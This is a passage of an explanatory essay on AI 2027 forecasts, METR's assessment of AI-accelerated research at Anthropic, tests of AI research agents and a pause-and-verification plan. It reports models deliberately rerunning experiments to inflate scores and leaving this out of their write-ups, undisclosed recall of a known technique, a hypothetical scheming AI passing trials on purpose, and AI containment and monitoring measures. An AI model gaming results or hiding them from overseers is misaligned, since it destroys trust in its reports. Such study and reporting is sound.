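The forecasters reasonably replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, not as time passes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the dispute in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes asked for too close a match with past data.

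The forecasters did not object to titotal's six curves, and said that section would have fit on their own blog. They argued that people have to make choices that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". But a model can also make a guess seem more certain than it is. They later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

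### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a broader objection in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades, with people in control throughout.

They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from getting organizations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

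Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the risk of AI takeover too. An AI has power only if people give it some, and they expect people to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. A dangerous system would then usually fail where it could do little damage. If they are right, the weak point in Kokotajlo's case is his claim that companies in a race will rely on an AI they have no good reason to trust. In Kokotajlo's account, however, a scheming AI would pass the early trials on purpose.

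Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argued that individuals often start using AI at work without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* also needs only one early adopter, the AI company itself. Hospitals and law firms could keep working as they do now while a company automated its own research.

That reply works better for the first part of the scenario than for the later part, where AIs run armies and factories. Building a robot economy takes permits, mines and machinery, and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had already overestimated how quickly new chip factories would ease a shortage. The scenario assumes that superintelligent planning would remove most such delays, but nobody can test that assumption yet.

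In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint essay in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it soon. So they disagree mainly about whether such a system is near.

Test scores alone won't resolve that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still predict very different dates for AGI, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work.

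### The December 2025 model

At the end of December, AI Futures Project replaced its separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which describes an AI company's progress through three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that the company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. This is a lower bar than the old superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and cheaper than people. The model still extends METR's trend, but makes it depend on computing power and better algorithms instead of on the date, so it slows if companies can't keep buying more chips.

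In the second stage, the AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third, AIs improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or run into limits. The model also estimates when the company will have a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for AGI, they now mean TED-AI.

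With Lifland's middle estimate for every input, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming each doubling took less time than the last. The new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the extra five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The old model did not account for improvements to algorithms getting harder to find, which means that doubling research speed doesn't double the rate of progress permanently. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the computing power needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the last.

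The model also estimated a lower chance of a runaway intelligence explosion. If AIs improved only in their judgment about research, with no new chips, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before in the middle case. The doublings got faster in only 38 percent of simulations. More chips and better coding can still lead to superintelligence, but usually more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

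Kokotajlo called the model the best of its kind but said he didn't trust it very much, especially on takeoff. His intuition was that an AC was at most five years away, but he suspected this was wrong and wrote, "I'm mostly just going with what the model says". He still expected basically the same sequence of events as in the scenario, perhaps a year or two slower.

One of titotal's complaints also applies to the new model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the model's 33 inputs, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move its date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons in this way. It predicts that nearly all AI research will be automated by about 2032, which is somewhat later than Kokotajlo's date but close enough to suggest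 that dates around 2030 don't depend on one disputed curve.

### What the *Guardian* compared

On January 6, 2026, the *Guardian* reported the new forecasts under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The next day, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The model that produced these dates doesn't forecast the destruction of humanity.

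In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues objected that the *Guardian* and several other outlets had compared dates that were not comparable. The old date, 2027, was the most likely year. The new dates came from the model's website, which then showed a run with Lifland's inputs, but the articles presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The table lists the dates separately.

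| Date | Milestone | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | The story in *AI 2027* |
| 2028 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median, April 2025 |
| Late 2029 | AC | Kokotajlo's median, January 2026 |
| December 2030 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median, January 2026 |
| Early 2032 | AC | Lifland's median, January 2026 |
| 2034 | Superintelligence | One run of the model with Lifland's inputs |
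| January 2035 | AGI | Lifland's median, January 2026 |

The 2034 date for superintelligence comes before Lifland's median date for AGI because it comes from running the model once with the middle value of every input. His AGI median takes in many possible futures, including some very slow ones, and his own adjustments to the model's results.

The *Guardian* was right that the forecasts had moved later, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years. Subtracting 2027 from 2034 would overstate the change as seven years. He had previously moved his median earlier by much more. According to AI Futures Project, it was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there until early 2025, then moved to 2028, to the end of 2029 that August, and to 2030 by November.

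### Grading the scenario's first year

By February 2026, the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025 could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared each numerical prediction with what had happened and calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. Progress that took 20 months instead of the predicted 10 would have a pace of 50 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category and got an overall pace between 58 and 66 percent, depending on how they averaged them. Their headline figure was roughly 65 percent.

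The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario's forecast was that AIs would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

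The grade for time horizons depended on the curve used for comparison. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace of the faulty curve that the team had shared with the public and titotal had criticized, but at 104 percent of the pace of a typical run of the actual model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and chose how to group the predictions. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered this a worse measure and used the less flattering grouped result. They also published a spreadsheet of the individual results, so others can redo the calculations.

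Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace involved more judgment. For example, they counted the prediction that coding agents would work more like employees as right in spirit, although few people were instructing agents through Slack or Teams as the scenario had described. Outside evidence somewhat supports the finding that coding test scores rose more slowly than in the scenario. Forecasters in a separate survey had predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent.

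A pace of 65 percent would delay the scenario without making it much less alarming. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take about 51 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the date to the middle of 2030. In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75 percent.

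### Later dates and the same 70 percent

When *The Daily Show* broadcast its segment on March 24, 2026, Kokotajlo's latest published medians were late 2029 for an AC and December 2030 for AGI. Nine days later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both dates earlier. His "something like five years" on the show closely matches the December 2030 date for AGI, which was four years and nine months after the broadcast. That makes it more likely that he was talking about when very capable AI would arrive than about when people would die.

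By then he had moved his dates later, but his public estimate of the risk was still 70 percent. The two are consistent if that figure is the chance of catastrophe at any date, or the chance once superintelligence exists. In December 2025 he gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would not exist by 2050. If AGI leads to superintelligence, and superintelligence carries a 70 percent risk, delaying superintelligence from 2028 to 2030 barely changes the eventual risk. The delay does lower the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date such as March 2031, because superintelligence is less likely to exist by then.

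However, Kokotajlo had written in 2023 that he would be "much more optimistic" if he thought there was more time, so later dates ought to have made him somewhat less worried. But the change in his forecast added little more than a year to the time left to prepare. In November 2023 his median for AGI was 2027, between three and four years away, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, not quite five years away. Whether the extra time should lower the 70 percent depends on how much safety work people do in it, and a small change would be easy to miss in a round number that he had called unstable.

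## April to November 2026: the dates move earlier again

Between April and November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward three times. By November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027, the year in the title of their scenario.

The first change came on April 2, shortly after the *Daily Show* broadcast. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median date for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what they mean by AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

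They gave four main reasons:

- METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and the trend in it was faster.
- Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, kept up with the fast trend that began in 2024.
- Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Lifland chose 4.5.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon an AC would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of work to one.

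A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the last two matter. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, a model that succeeds at one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time needs 12.6 doublings to reach three-year tasks. That takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts the 50 to 44. The project's own model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved by less than this, but most of the change in this simple version comes from the faster doubling. That is reassuring, because the doubling time is based on measurements, while the lower requirement is based on one forecaster's impression of one model.

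The forecasters also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release. Some researchers they respected at AI companies still expected AI to automate research even sooner than Kokotajlo did. The forecasters gave this only a little weight, because many other researchers expected it later.

### Forecasting from the speed of coding

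By August the project had found two more ways to date the AC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

One of the new methods uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they look at uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed. If the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, the wait for an AC is

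doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, these estimates put the AC's arrival in May 2028.

The evidence for the first number varies widely. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April, the average answer was 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, where AI probably helps less than it does with coding.

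The doubling time is based largely on the same surveys, in which uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, though this only distorts the doubling time if they exaggerate more than they used to. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

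The table shows what happens to the date when one of his three numbers changes.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |

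The second row uses the uplift that the full AI Futures Model requires for an AC in its middle case, which adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters had disagreed about the requirement by years of work. The present uplift matters more, since raising it from 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, to the Anthropic survey's 4 makes the date a year and eight months earlier.

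All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method only sets how much progress an AC requires. The same model then calculates when AI companies will have made that much progress.

### Five years, on his own numbers

The August update also gave each forecaster's full range for the AC, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can.

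| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These ranges allow a better test of the five-year deadline that some outlets attached to Kokotajlo's 70 percent. On the day of the broadcast, he thought AGI was only slightly more likely than not to arrive by March 2031, when the five years end. Even if superintelligence followed immediately and carried a 70 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of it causing one by then would be a little over 35 percent.

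By August he gave the AC more than a 90 percent chance of arriving before March 2031. If his figure was 93 percent and superintelligence always followed by that date, a 70 percent risk would give a 65 percent chance of catastrophe by then. His views imply a lower figure, since superintelligence might take a few years after the AC, and governments or companies might slow things down. So his numbers did not support a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within five years at any point between March and August.

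Lifland gave even the AC only a little more than a 50 percent chance by March 2031.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn, outsiders had to estimate how much AI was helping the companies from surveys, released models and what the companies chose to disclose. Then Anthropic let METR look at its internal data. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

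METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

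Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3.

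METR also guessed that AI caused "perhaps 80 percent" of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speedup, but it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

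The public can examine the case that Anthropic's progress got faster, but largely has to trust METR on why, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say what kinds of evidence were missing and how much its findings depended on them, and it added that much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations.

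In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 had posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why doubling is a lot

A twofold speedup takes far more than twice the work, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the team, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It is therefore a bigger gain than it may sound to someone who can write an email five times faster with a chatbot.

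*AI 2027* attributes half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power for training. If that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall speed of progress, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If research work and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work done. Tripling that speed then takes nine times as much work.

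Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the amount of help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers would now need a speedup of very roughly ten times. She compared it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal models made them about 12 times as fast.

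Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that the company already had.

### November: back to 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given a SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

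They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This follows fairly directly from METR's two published numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72. Starting from 2 instead of 1.9 gives 1.8, or 1.74 if the causes multiply instead of adding. By this measure the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although on the scenario's other predictions it had been running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

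The project's own model had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. His August estimates explain why the chance was so low. He thought AI made coding twice as fast, with the extra speed doubling every five months. At that rate, a tenfold uplift, Cotra's rough figure for doubling overall progress, would arrive in about 16 months, at the end of 2027. METR seemed to have found the effects of such an uplift more than a year early, and not only in coding.

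Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion. A surprise this large could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so he was surprised too.

To get new dates, the forecasters combined several quick methods.

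| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness for each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
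| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method runs the old model many times and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Those runs are few and unusual, and progress is fast in all of them. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. The other methods draw on much the same evidence from one company, so the six rows shouldn't count as six independent estimates.

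The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They said the modeling might contain errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusions. The size of the change is also a reason for caution, because a forecast that can move this far in three months could move back. In August, Lifland's median for the AC was January 2030. Three months later he thought a SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027, and the biggest reason was an assessment with most of its best evidence blacked out.

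### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

Some people who took METR's work seriously still thought the project had gone too far. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed the findings in an earlier explainer, then changed his mind. His main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), was that METR had ruled out training as the cause but had said much less about the chips researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculated that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

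In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he estimated that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 percent. In his model, progress in algorithms is proportional to (work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45, though he said the conclusion doesn't depend on those exact numbers. If AI's share were half of a twofold speedup, AI alone would speed up progress about 1.5 times instead of 1.7. That is still more than Greenblatt had expected, but it changes the outlook because chips are expensive, while an AI researcher can be copied cheaply once it exists.

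Tadepalli also doubted the staff polls. He worked out that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, let alone twelve, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI. He calculated that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's researchers work at a different company, and they were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out the help they would have got from the older model. The truth is probably somewhere in the wide gap between the two figures, as Tadepalli expected.

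METR's findings, even if all correct, can't settle his remaining objection, because METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research. His objection is about the step from a SAR to an AI that beats experts at everything else. The project's model treats that step as more AI research, but he says it may need data from fields where data is slow and expensive to collect.

Davidson, whose work on diminishing returns the project had borrowed, made a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thought the findings were strong evidence that companies would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A twofold speedup from extra work alone would refute economists who think that a fixed supply of chips stops nearly all gains. But chips could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always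 found more plausible. Even the refutation depends on Anthropic not having given its researchers many more chips, and Tadepalli thinks it did. Davidson and Mowshowitz were both less bullish than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under".

### AIs left to do research alone

If a SAR is a year away, current AIs ought to be fairly good at research already. Two groups tested this by giving AI agents a research problem that people had recently solved and withholding the answer.

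*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

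The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, ignored instructions about how to divide its time, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the two questions with different software, failed in almost all the same ways.

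Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", so they would have expected this result. They released the grades and as much of the agent's work as they could, so others can judge its quality.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that produced a numerical score rather than a grade. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. It compared their methods with a recent technique in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique or could look it up.

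Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models exaggerated their results. They had repeatedly run nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their notes show that this was deliberate. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

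Newer models did better, but the human technique was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without disclosing this, and still fell short of the original. These models had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to come up with it. Owen and Bye expect models to improve at this, since recent ones did far better than those of a year earlier would have.

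None of this contradicts METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers still choose the questions and notice when a result is suspiciously good, and an AI that does nearly all the engineering could speed them up enormously without being able to replace them. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where somebody has already decided what counts as success. Both experiments used models older than the best ones Anthropic had internally in October.

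They do count against an early SAR, because the agents lacked the skill that separates a SAR from an AC. By September 2026, AI in the typical run of the project's filtered model is as good as an average researcher at judging what to try next. The agents in these tests fell well short of that a few months earlier. Either the models inside Anthropic had improved a great deal since then, or the fast runs start from a point that AI hasn't reached yet.

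### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what had happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

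Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but some still missed badly. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

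*AI 2027* came out of this as one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. It was too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd took the 70 to 90 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's own grading, so it isn't independent, but the revenue figures and test scores are easy to check.

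This record should make people slower to dismiss Kokotajlo's dates just because they are early. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, because nobody has yet scored a forecast of that. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic growth by now, so faster progress on tests hasn't yet meant faster change everywhere else.

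By the end of November the disagreement over timing had narrowed to that step. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil met on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on November 27, where Patel summarized their odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert as about 20 percent for Erdil and above 50 percent for Kokotajlo. Erdil himself gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of runaway progress on fixed computing power over the next three years. His median estimate for AI automating all work is 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might happen in 2028 or 2029.

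If both men put the risk from superintelligence at 70 percent, Kokotajlo's odds would imply at least a 35 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 that ends in catastrophe, and Erdil's would imply 14 percent. Erdil would probably put the risk lower, since he gives more weight to how pleasant current AIs are. Both agreed that the gap between their odds wasn't huge and that the world would need a sensible plan in either case.

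## July 2026: a plan to lower the risk

Kokotajlo's 70 percent depends partly on his guesses about whether companies will keep racing and whether governments will make them stop, so it should fall if they behave better than he expects. In 2023 most of his hope rested on people agreeing to hold off building dangerous AI for several years. In July 2026 he and his colleagues described in detail how such an agreement could work.

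Their new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on July 9. Kokotajlo and Larsen are among its six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Like *AI 2027*, it goes year by year, but the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors assume that the American government follows their advice. Other countries act in their own interest and sometimes try to thwart America, as Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). (He wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author this time.)

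In August Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody writes out what they would involve. He hopes other people will publish scenarios for their own plans.

### The deal with China

In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. That is Larsen's median date and somewhat later than Kokotajlo expects. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal to slow down together. Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating.

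They start with the chips:

1. Both governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most sit in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move the chips to registered data centers, where each side can install and check monitoring equipment. This equipment would take one or two years to get ready.
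4. Companies publish what they do in the data centers where they train models and run experiments, including their training methods.

Under the plan, people's conversations with chatbots would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could see whether it was doing so. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

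### Checking that a data center isn't training a model

The privacy rule creates a loophole, since a company could secretly train a model in a data center that is supposed to serve customers. Kokotajlo's main answer is to limit the bandwidth between chips, which would make training there extremely inefficient.

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each process different examples, then combine their results so that every group keeps the same version of the model. At each step they exchange about as much data as the model itself contains. Chips used to answer customers' questions mostly need to send out text, which is far less data.

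Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers stored in two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. One group of chips can hold a full copy, and inspectors limit each group's outside connection to 1 gigabit per second, about the speed of a fast home connection. Sending 2 terabytes would take almost four and a half hours. A training run that sent this much data at each of 100,000 steps would spend about 51 years exchanging data. The same connection could carry roughly 20 million words of answers every second, so customers wouldn't notice the limit.

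A cheat could cut the 51 years to 37 days by letting the groups work separately and combining their results only once every 500 steps. Researchers have trained models in much this way, though mostly far smaller ones. Inspectors could respond by making the limit a hundred times stricter, which would raise the 37 days to about ten years and still leave room for 200,000 words a second. But cheats could also compress the data, and some kinds of training mostly involve having a model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A bandwidth limit would therefore need other checks as well.

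*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a minimal version of such a limit running on real hardware and calls for further development. Another check is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable for inspection. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that monitoring traffic in and out of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost. Monitoring the traffic inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and inspectors would probably have to sample it at random because there is so much of it.

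Sampling can work well for detecting a long training run. If inspectors checked a random 1 percent of the hours in a month, they would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of missing a month-long run entirely. That assumes they would recognize training when they saw it, which is the harder problem.

### How 2030 becomes 2040

Companies keep training better models in the early 2030s, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the top human experts and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment.

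Because people wouldn't yet know whether they could trust these AIs, the plan relies at first on containing them. The data centers' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each AI's actions, and people read its reasoning. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before anyone builds one. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

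The authors don't want to wait much longer than they have to, because treaties tend to collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't find every computer capable of this.

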